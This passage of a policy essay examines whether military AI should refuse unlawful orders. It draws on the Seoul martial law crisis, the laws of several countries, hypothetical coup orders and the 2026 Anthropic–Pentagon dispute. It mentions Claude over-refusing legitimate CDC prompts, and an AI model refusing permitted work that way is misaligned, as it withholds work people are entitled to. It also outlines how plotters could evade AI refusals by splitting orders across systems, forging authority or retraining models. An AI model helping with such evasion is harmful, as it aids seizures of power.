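Open refusal is the easiest part of the human safeguard to describe and write into a specification, but it accounted for only part of the safeguard's effect in Seoul. Much of the rest came from habits that engineers might treat as faults and remove.

Human personnel differ in how they judge orders. Yoon's plan met lawyers who objected to a search, an airspace controller who wanted to know the purpose of a flight, and soldiers who went to eat noodles. Someone who had prepared an answer for the lawyers would still have had to deal with the controller. Using AI from independent suppliers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as a guard against hidden loyalties, could also restore some of this variety. Giving one model many different job titles would restore much less.

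Delay is another. Human organisations are slow even when nobody resists, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate them. Kim's question is probably the easiest part of his conduct to copy. A machine could decline to enter a capital city until someone gave a specific purpose for the mission and an official outside the operation accepted it. That would help only if the delay gave a parliament or court time to act.

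Soldiers also talk about refusals. News of Xu's conduct immediately reached the students, although the authorities never announced it. At his trial, prosecutors read out foreign news reports and leaflets from Tiananmen Square that called him a hero. A machine's refusal might be recorded only in a log that the plotters control, and they could delete the record and try another order. To have the same effect as a leak, a record of the refusal would have to reach someone outside the plot automatically. In Singh's terms, it would also have to reach other commanders while they were still deciding what to do.

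Fear of later punishment is the hardest thing to reproduce in an AI. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that South Korea's elected leaders had imprisoned earlier coup-makers, and that the paratroopers sent to the Assembly grew up learning that history. The courts have now given officers more reason to fear punishment. Seoul Shinmun's *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026) reports that former officers involved in blockading the Assembly and running arrest teams were sentenced to between five and 12 years, although the court acquitted some defendants. Cho's indictment may have a more mixed effect. It gives officers a reason not to send troops, but one who has already sent them may conclude that stopping halfway will not keep him out of prison.

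Prison cannot deter a machine, so the threat of it would have to fall on the few officers and technicians who pass orders to the machine and keep it running. A law could preserve some of the deterrent effect by making each of them answerable for the unlawful orders they helped carry out.

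## Which orders count as unlawful

A machine built to refuse unlawful orders needs a rule for recognising them. Military law has different tests for when a soldier may disobey an order, when a soldier must disobey it, and when obedience excuses a crime, and these tests can give different answers about the same order. Suppose an American officer tells a sergeant to search a newspaper's office, and the search is illegal for reasons only a lawyer would spot. The sergeant may refuse, because US military law punishes soldiers only for disobeying lawful orders. But no criminal law requires her to refuse, and if she carries out the search, a court will probably excuse her.

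### May disobey, must disobey, excused for obeying

Soldiers who disobey an order because they think it is unlawful take a legal risk. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for US military trials, courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. The relevant parts of the Manual are reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). A lawful order also needs a valid military purpose, as the Navy and Marine Corps appeal court repeated in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). A soldier's conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful order. If a soldier wilfully disobeys an officer and a military judge later finds that the order was lawful, the penalty can be five years in prison, or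 death in wartime.

Challenging a whole mission is even harder. In *United States v. New*, a soldier argued that a United Nations deployment to Macedonia and the order to wear UN insignia there were illegal. The judge ruled that both were lawful and did not let the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, hear evidence to the contrary.

The duty to disobey does not cover every unlawful order. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people, but they do not have to screen orders for doubtful legal points. Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, writes in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026) that US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. If a soldier follows an unlawful order to kill someone,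 prosecutors can charge the soldier with the killing but not with obeying the order.

Germany's duty is wider, because section 11 of the Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to follow an order if doing so would be any crime, not just a war crime. They may also ignore orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose. German criminal law forbids using force to stop parliament from exercising its powers, so a German soldier would have a duty to refuse an order to blockade the Bundestag for that purpose.

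Israel's test for manifestly unlawful orders comes from the trial over the Kafr Qasim massacre. In October 1956, Israeli forces killed 49 residents of the Arab village who were coming home from their fields. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that Israel had declared a curfew half an hour earlier and the villagers did not know about it. Judge Benjamin Halevy held that the order to shoot was manifestly unlawful, and that a warning flies over such an order "like a black flag". According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, the trial established this doctrine in Israeli military law. Soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

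Halevy required illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", as quoted in Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*, and excluded illegality that is merely formal or obscure. An order can meet one part of this test without the other. For example, an order to falsify a fuel log is obviously illegal but not revolting. Experts also disagree about which orders qualify. Just Security describes an op-ed about a May 2023 airstrike by Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's internal security service. Bachar saw a black flag because commanders did not deny knowing that about ten civilians would die, but the people who approved the strike evidently did not see one.

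A person who commits a crime by obeying an unlawful order can sometimes be excused under the superior orders defence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the defence only if the person had a legal obligation to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defence mainly for war crimes. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack describes Article 33 as a compromise between governments that wanted no such defence and others, chiefly the United States, that worried about soldiers who could face punishment whether they obeyed or not.

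In American law, obeying orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. German law similarly holds a soldier who obeys a criminal order culpable only if they realised it was criminal or this was obvious from what they knew. A German court decision published by the law journal HRRS defines "obvious" as what anyone would recognise without further thought, judged by the standard of a conscientious average soldier. In *United States v. Calley*, the appeal of the officer convicted over My Lai, Chief Judge Darden objected that the American test was too strict for combat and allowed courts to convict people who lacked ordinary understanding.

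Many orders are therefore unlawful but not manifestly so, and soldiers can usually obey them without punishment. A careful plan to seize power would rely mostly on orders like these.

### Why the tests fit machines badly

In the superior orders defence, courts use the "manifestly unlawful" standard to help decide whether to excuse a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order. A machine designed to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders would carry out every unlawful order that a soldier could be excused for obeying.

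The reasons for excusing soldiers who obey unlawful orders mostly don't apply to machines. In *Guidance orders coercive orders*, Vallini (2026) attributes soldiers' limited excuse for following orders to mistakes of fact or law, duress and instinctive obedience. Nobody can threaten a machine with prison, and a machine that obeys by reflex does so because its designers made it that way. A machine can be mistaken, but its mistakes will differ from a soldier's. Armies still need most orders carried out promptly, which is one reason to presume that orders are lawful.

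The tests also depend on what an ordinary person would find obvious. A model may have far more legal knowledge than a corporal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025. Such a model could spot in seconds an illegality that Halevy would have called obscure, and it would be odd to make it ignore the finding. Some scholars cited in the proceedings would hold AI to a higher standard than ordinary people, as the law already does with professionals. But a corporal may know facts the model lacks, such as that the colonel giving the order was arrested that morning.

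A broad order such as "Secure the capital district" also may not specify any particular act whose legality can be tested when the order arrives. To convict someone of wilfully disobeying an officer, a US court needs an order that was "a specific mandate to do or not to do a specific act". The German definition, as taught in the Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, is also an instruction to behave in a particular way. Under the Law of War Manual, troops should not read an order as implicitly authorising violations of the law of war. That rule would be worth copying, and a machine could apply it to all law. If a commander said "make sure there is no disruption on Thursday", the machine would then look only for lawful ways to comply.

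The tests were also designed mainly for atrocities, where a single order usually reveals the crime. Maurer suggests that soldiers are less likely to question an order when it comes from a high-ranking person they trust and concerns a routine task. In a coup led by a president, the orders would come from the highest rank, and most of the tasks would be routine.

Recent US practice shows how much the tests can miss, even in lethal operations. In 2025 the United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs. Most expert commentators concluded that the strikes were illegal, but Maurer finds nothing in the Manual's description of a lawful order that would have helped a drone operator recognize this. He contrasts the strikes with an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, which would be clearly illegal.

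An order is even harder to judge when its harmful effects are far away. In *Al Hassan*, the International Criminal Court's first ruling on Article 33, the judges held that the defence of superior orders covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist. Langmack objects that someone who arranges supplies from a distant command centre may find it harder to recognise the crime than the person who commits it. Many of the people left in an automated force, and many of its machines, would do this kind of remote support work.

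### Four orders to one force

Suppose a president loses an election, claims fraud and declares an emergency. Ghiotto (2025) opens an article on military orders with a similar president, who refuses to concede and accuses the winner of stealing the election. Here the president also commands the force of 2,000 autonomous units in the capital and sends it four orders. Which orders the system refuses depends on whether it follows a narrow rule, refusing only manifestly unlawful orders, or a broad rule, refusing any order that probably violates any law.

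**Fire on unarmed protesters.** Legality depends mainly on whether anyone in the crowd poses an immediate threat to life. The units' cameras can usually show what people are holding and doing. If the order itself describes the protesters as unarmed, the system refuses under either rule. But a real order would probably refer to "armed rioters at the north gate". A soldier may presume that such an order is lawful unless they know otherwise, so the narrow rule helps only if the units check the description and rely on their own camera footage when the two conflict. Brendan Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers should verify what a machine tells them against other surveillance before they act on it. A machine that can refuse orders should likewise check what its commanders tell it. The broad rule would also stop the units from firing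 whenever the threat was doubtful, which could protect a real gunman hiding in the crowd.

An order to guard the parliament building looks lawful, and after a bombing most members would welcome it. Whether it is lawful depends on who controls security there, what authority the president has to use troops and whom the guards will keep out. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use troops to enforce the law without authorisation from the Constitution or Congress. The Insurrection Act provides that authorisation "whenever the President considers" that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. An AI system can read both laws but cannot check what the president sincerely considers. Under the narrow rule, it would guard the building. Under the broad rule, it might demand proof of authority and leave parliament unprotected during a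 real attack. It would be better for the system to accept the order but keep letting members in, since guarding a parliament does not require locking them out.

**Keep legislators out under a disputed emergency decree.** This order may be unlawful even if the decree is valid. South Korea's constitution allows special measures under martial law that affect the powers of the executive and the courts, but it does not mention the powers of the legislature. A system in Seoul could therefore refuse to shut out the Assembly without deciding whether there was a real emergency. Other constitutions are less clear. The system would also need to know whether there was a bomb in the chamber and whether the members could meet elsewhere. Under the narrow rule, the system would probably obey, because the law is in dispute and nobody is being hurt, while under the broad rule it would refuse if it thought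 the exclusion was more likely illegal than not.

An order to cut communications in one district could help police stop someone from setting off a bomb remotely, or it could isolate a parliament before a vote. Its legality depends on the reason, the legal basis, the duration and the area affected. The system would have the place and time, and might have information that a vote was due, but it would have to rely on the commander for the reason. Under the narrow rule, it would carry out the order. Under the broad rule, it would request proof of legal authority, which a plotter could forge. If Singh is right that a coup succeeds when officers believe it already has, blocking the other side's communications may be one of the most useful things a plotter can do.

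A president would probably send the orders in a different sequence, telling the force first to guard the building, then to cut communications, then to close the doors. Under the narrow rule, the force would carry out all three and refuse only to shoot, by which point shooting might be unnecessary. A system that considered the orders together would have a better chance of recognising the plan, because an order to shut parliament is more suspicious when the system has just cut off the district's phones. A plotter could get around this by giving each order to a separate system that had no information about the others.

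### Comparing rules for refusal

Instead of following the narrow or broad rule, a system could refuse orders to commit any of a short list of constitutional crimes, such as using force to stop an election or to prevent a legislature from meeting. Or it could refuse to help defeat elections and courts even when the law allows it.

| Rule | Fire on unarmed protesters | Guard parliament | Keep legislators out | Cut communications |
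|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only manifestly unlawful orders | Refuses | Obeys | Probably obeys | Obeys |
| Refuse probable violations of any law | Refuses | May demand proof of authority | Refuses if the exclusion is probably illegal | Depends on the stated reason |
| Refuse a short list of constitutional crimes | Not covered unless listed | Obeys | Refuses | Obeys unless it would clearly disrupt a vote |
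| Refuse acts that defeat elections or courts, even if legal | Not covered unless it serves that end | Obeys | Refuses, even if a new law allows it | Refuses if it suspects that aim |

The narrow rule is familiar to soldiers and rarely gets in their way. It could cause some false refusals, for instance if an enemy staged a scene to make a lawful attack look like a massacre. Its main weakness is that it allows a bloodless coup. A commander can also disguise a violent order by describing the victims as fighters.

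Maurer's proposed definition of an unlawful order comes close to the broad rule. An order would be unlawful if it directed a crime or other violation of law, infringed the recipient's rights, exceeded the authority of the person who gave it, or contradicted the Constitution. It would also be unlawful if it was not "clear, specific, and narrowly drawn" to accomplish a valid military purpose. For human soldiers, this last condition would push commanders to explain what they want, but a machine that applied it literally might have to refuse "secure the district" and almost every other broad mission.

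The broad rule would also produce many false refusals. Suppose a force receives 10,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful. If the system refuses nine of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, it will wrongly refuse about 100 orders, and more than 90% of its refusals will be mistakes. Commanders would soon treat each refusal as a malfunction and demand a way to override it, which a plotter could use.

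A short list would produce far fewer false refusals. If only 50 lawful orders a year concerned a legislature, court or polling place, the same 1% error rate would cause one false refusal every two years. The list of exceptions could be equally short, with entries such as evacuating a chamber during a fire.

The list is hard to draft. US law already defines some crimes that could go on it, and The Orders Project reprints several of them. Members of the armed forces may not stop qualified voters from voting, interfere with election officials or try to set voters' qualifications. It is also a crime for an officer to keep "troops or armed men" at a polling place unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. Read literally, that wording might not cover drones, which are not men and arguably not troops. These laws protect elections better than they protect a sitting legislature,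 so the list would need a separate item on keeping Congress from meeting. It should describe the result that the system must not help bring about, whatever equipment it uses. Even then, a plotter could try to stay just outside the wording, for instance by delaying members one by one at the cordon, as described earlier.

All three rules can fail if the plotters change the law first or use real emergency powers. The rule that protects elections and courts regardless of the law is meant for this situation, as is the legitimacy test in Anthropic's constitution. But the system must then decide which legal acts are illegitimate, and it might refuse to help postpone an election after an earthquake or to enforce a lawful dissolution of parliament. A president who claims the election was stolen will also argue that keeping the winner out protects democracy, and a system without firm rules might be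 persuaded.

This rule also gives up much of what makes law attractive as a standard. Laws have democratic backing and, according to Lawfare, tend to be more precise than moral principles about what they forbid. They also come from a recognised set of sources, whereas no list of moral principles has comparable authority.

One compromise is to keep the short list but drop the condition that the act be illegal. Apart from the listed exceptions, the system would then never use force to stop a legislature from meeting or an election from taking place, even if current law allowed it. This covers the most dangerous legal acts without requiring the system to judge legitimacy in general. A legislature could adopt the list in advance, which would partly answer the objection that engineers chose it.

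A system could also combine these rules with the grades of refusal described earlier. It could decline manifestly unlawful uses of force and anything on the short list, but only warn or ask for authority when it suspected another violation. It would then guard the building, refuse to shoot the protesters or shut out the legislators, and question the order to cut communications. That order would remain the weak point, because a plotter with a plausible answer could still get it carried out.

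### Which laws, and how much doubt

More than 40 scholars from law, computer science and related fields attended the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI in August 2025, but they did not agree on which laws such systems should follow or how strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues had raised the question earlier, arguing that obeying the Constitution and the law against murder matters far more than obeying the rule against jaywalking, and that a duty to follow every law might be too burdensome. Workshop participants also warned, citing research on automated enforcement, that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that rarely enforced rules can become much harsher when machines apply them every time.

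Choosing a small set of laws does not remove the uncertainty. Under the laws of war, the workshop's case study, proportionality requires a judgment about military advantage that, according to one view quoted there, no abstract calculation can settle. States also often consider it largely impossible to define when a civilian has joined the fighting.

Another question in the proceedings is whether a law-following system should be textualist, following the words of a law, or purposivist, following its purpose. Suppose the law forbids preventing a legislature from meeting, and a commander orders two-hour security checks at every door just before a vote. A strict textualist system might comply, since each member will eventually get in. A purposivist system would be more likely to recognize that the checks defeat the law's purpose, but it would also be easier to talk into exceptions, because a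 commander could argue that the law's real purpose was to keep the members safe.

When the law is unclear, a system could rely on its own legal reasoning, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to radical conclusions that threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more intuitive for the system to predict how a court would rule, though they point out that this is difficult because many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. They would also forbid the system from counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. A court that sits after a successful coup may approve everything the plotters did, so in a coup it also seems necessary for the system to predict the ruling of a court that is free to rule against them.

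However well a system predicts whether an order is unlawful, it also needs a threshold for refusing. Let *p* be the probability that an order is unlawful, *H* the harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *L* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*). The broad rule's threshold of "probably unlawful", or 50%, is therefore right only when the two harms are equal. If wrongly obeying is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, the system should refuse when *p* is above 10%. For an air-defence battery, wrongly refusing might be nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, which would raise the threshold to 90%.

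A military AI should have a low threshold for refusing an order to keep legislators out of parliament. If it wrongly lets them in, the government can usually ask a court to close the building the next morning, whereas wrongly keeping them out could end an elected government. But a low threshold also makes the system easier to obstruct. If a 10% chance that an order is unlawful is enough for the system to refuse, someone who wants to stop a lawful order only has to create a little doubt about it.

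## Who decides which orders are unlawful

A rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders settles little until someone decides which orders are unlawful. If a president orders an automated force to keep legislators out of parliament, the legislators will call it a coup, even though the president claims the order is lawful. The AI controlling the force will have to act on one side's interpretation of the law or on its own.

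Deciding which orders are unlawful involves three separate powers. The first is the power to write the rule, such as a law that no automated force may stop a legislature from meeting. The second is the power to interpret the rule in a live case, for example by deciding whether a security check at the doors amounts to stopping the legislature from meeting. The third is the power to change the system afterwards by retraining it, replacing its model or altering its settings.

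In a human army, a legislature writes the law, commanders and their lawyers apply it during operations, and a court may rule on it years later. Nobody can retrain 2,000 soldiers over a weekend to follow different rules. A military AI could be changed that quickly, so whoever can change it can override both those who write the law and those who interpret it. A president who could neither get a rule repealed nor get the system to misread it could install a version without that rule.

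### The candidates

| Candidate | Claim to legitimacy | Speed | How a usurper could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | The law gives them authority over their forces and holds them responsible | Seconds | Promote loyal officers |
| The executive's lawyers | Legal training and a formal duty to advise | Minutes to weeks | Replace those who object |
| The developer | Knows the system best, but has no public mandate | Months, through training | Threaten its contracts or recruit an insider |
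| The legislature | Voters elect it to make law | Hours in a crisis, usually months | Win a compliant majority or stop it from meeting |
| Courts | The last word on what the law means | Hours at best, often months | Appoint, detain or ignore judges |
| A mixed body | Borrowed from the institutions that appoint it | Minutes, if members are on call | Control the appointments or prevent a quorum |
| The model itself | None of its own; it applies rules that others wrote | Seconds | Retrain it or feed it false information |

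The legislature has the best claim to write the rule on which orders a military AI should treat as unlawful. It can act years before a crisis, when nobody knows which side the rule will help, and anyone plotting to misuse the force would then have to repeal the rule in public. But a legislature can also write a bad rule. A captured majority could tell the force to treat opposition members as rebels. Today, developers write much of the rule simply because they train the models.

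Interpretation is harder to assign. Only the commander and the model are sure to be available when a unit has to act, and the commander may be part of an unlawful plot. Bribes and threats to a career wouldn't sway the model, but it gets much of its information from the people giving it orders, who could mislead it. A court or a mixed panel would be more independent. It could rule on an order to close the parliament building, but it would be too slow to judge whether someone in a crowd is raising a rifle or an umbrella.

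If the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models applied to an automated force, routine procurement could change the force's behavior several times a year. The White House memorandum's rule against unapproved modifications should stop a developer from quietly removing a model's refusal to follow certain orders, but the executive branch could still ask for the removal.

### Government lawyers and the boat strikes

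The US strikes on alleged drug boats, which began on 2 September 2025, show how executive branch lawyers can settle a legal question for everyone who has to act on it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that the strikes were lawful because the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. According to the Washington Post, the office also said in its opinion that personnel who took part would not be exposed to future prosecution. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, which covers the region, had objected in August, but more senior officials overruled him.

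A drone operator with doubts therefore faced a formal opinion that the strikes were legal, some assurance about taking part, and a possible court martial for refusing. Two machines with the same sentence in their specifications about refusing unlawful orders could act differently in this situation, because one built to follow the executive's legal opinions would fire, while one built to predict the ruling of an independent court might well refuse.

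A president planning a coup would want an opinion like this in advance. The Office of Legal Counsel answers to the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss. Military lawyers are somewhat further from politics, but in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A defense secretary taking part in a coup would have the same authority to remove them. A careful plotter would use it early, because military lawyers made the clearest refusals in Seoul in 2024.

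The argument over the strikes soon turned to who may talk about refusing orders. On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not name a specific order, and they stated US military law correctly. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon then moved to reduce the retirement rank of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain. In February 2026, a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly.

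Hardly anyone in this dispute denied that troops may refuse unlawful orders, but the White House maintained that all of the president's orders were lawful. A published rule for machines could run into the same problem if everyone endorses it but the executive insists that it never applies.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a company could limit what the military does with its model. Most of the undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations,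 for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon AI portal, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

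In its public statement of 26 February, Anthropic excluded fully autonomous weapons for the reliability reasons described earlier, and mass domestic surveillance because the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Both exclusions therefore covered some legal uses.

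The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger national security systems, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

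Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also had a practical worry that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He said the company had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to an exclusion. A commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during a battle. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

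Anthropic refused the demand on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for the ban on contractors. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

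OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but the excerpts it published also barred the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause looks weak, because the Pentagon's directive has never required a person to approve each engagement. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it kept control of its safety systems and that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

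The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first law covers covert acts by an adversary, such as sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

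The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read a 2018 procurement law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models that stay "trapped in amber". They also disagreed with the California court about retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between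 accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

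The military has largely replaced Anthropic's models. In September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off them and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the targeting system, had switched to other models months earlier, and its users were trying newer ones from OpenAI and xAI. Both companies' models had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

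Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers would also give some protection against a hidden loyalty in one company's model. But if every contract contains the same "any lawful use" clause, the contracts will differ little in what they forbid, however many suppliers there are.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's exclusions were contract terms, and no part of this dispute depended on a military model refusing an order. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions. It could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already deployed. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon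 had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

A contract deters breaches through their consequences, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier. An agency that expects to need the supplier next year has some reason to comply, but coup plotters who expect to control the government by the next day do not. A trained refusal takes effect when the model receives the order, even if the developer never learns of it.

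Trained refusals are also harder to adjust than contract terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. The parties to a contract can agree on an exception in one phone call, but nobody can waive a trained refusal that way. This rigidity is inconvenient for a public health agency, but it would be the main advantage of trained refusals during a coup.

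The difference may be smaller in law than in engineering. The D.C. Circuit treated training as a way for a company to control what its product does. On that reasoning, a company that, without the Pentagon's agreement, trained a military model to refuse certain orders might count as a supply chain risk, even if it meant well. The company could answer that refusing unlawful orders takes away no lawful function, but it would still have to agree with the Pentagon about which orders are unlawful. The problem would mostly disappear if the government itself had specified which orders the model should refuse.

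A military that worries about unpredictable, hidden behaviour in AI models also has good reason to write down the refusals it wants and test for them before deployment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so the worry applies to all of them.

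The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause gives it no right to use a model unlawfully, so a model that refused only unlawful orders would be consistent with the clause. But in practice the Pentagon decides what counts as lawful, because usually nobody else can see how it uses the model.

### Whether a company may set limits on the state

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, technology analyst Ben Thompson argues against Anthropic on the grounds that voters elect the president and Congress but did not elect Dario Amodei, the company's CEO. Thompson shares the worry about AI surveillance, but thinks the remedy is new laws and stronger oversight by people who answer to the public. He thinks letting an executive in San Francisco decide would lead to something more despotic.

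Thompson also argues that if AI is as important as Amodei has implied, no government will let a private company keep independent control of it. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Thompson's view, the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. He did not want this to happen to Anthropic, and he called the attempt to cut it off from military contractors extreme.

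The democratic argument is a good reason for the legislature, rather than the developer, to write the rule. The argument from power is much less useful. Thompson uses the phrase "might makes right", and by that standard a president who used an obedient drone force to stay in office would also be entitled to decide what was lawful.

In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written for Astral Codex Ten before the deadline passed, Scott Alexander defends Anthropic on grounds of freedom of contract. He points out that the Pentagon had agreed to the original terms and was the side trying to change them. In his view, it could refuse to buy a product with conditions and go to OpenAI or Google, but it could not reasonably sign the contract, demand new terms and threaten to ruin the company for saying no. He argues that citizens must obey the state's laws, and that those laws protect freedom of contract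 and conscience.

Alexander also doubts that "all lawful purposes" protects anyone, because an unlawful use would probably be so secret that the supplier could not mention it, let alone challenge it in court. He admits that much the same applies to the promises Anthropic wanted, since the Pentagon could sign them and then break them. He guesses that Anthropic would then refuse to help, and that the Pentagon would find it hard to sue over classified work.

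Freedom of contract lets a company refuse to supply the military, but the military can then find a more willing supplier, as the Pentagon had done by September. If suppliers with scruples leave, the models in military use may end up with fewer limits than before. The same freedom would also allow a company to sell a perfectly obedient force to a president who wanted one.

Although the two writers seem far apart, both accept, as the California court did, that the Pentagon may replace Anthropic, and both thought the punishment excessive. Neither argument settles what a model should do if someone gives it an unlawful order after the military has bought it.

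The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came closer to that question in a March 2026 essay, where he asked whom AI should be aligned to. An AI might defer to its developer, its user, the law or its own sense of morality, and someone has to decide which comes first when they conflict. Patel sided with Anthropic in the lawsuit and joined a brief listed on the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

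Who should decide may depend on the kind of decision. A military model should follow its user unless doing so would break the law. The developer's claim to decide is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a model can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer, and Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons rested mainly on such a question. Its exclusion of surveillance rested more on a judgment about values, which Congress has a better claim to make. The model will have to use its own judgment when no one else is there to interpret the rule, so the rule should be narrow enough for the model to apply.

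### Sharing the power

Giving each of the three powers to a different body does not by itself make capture harder. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10% chance of capturing each body and needs only one of the powers to get an unlawful order carried out. The plotter's chance of success is then about 27%, compared with 10% if a single body held all three powers. If each power required the agreement of two independent bodies, with a different pair for each power, the chance would fall to about 3%. So the proposals for sharing power are most useful when they give a second body a veto.

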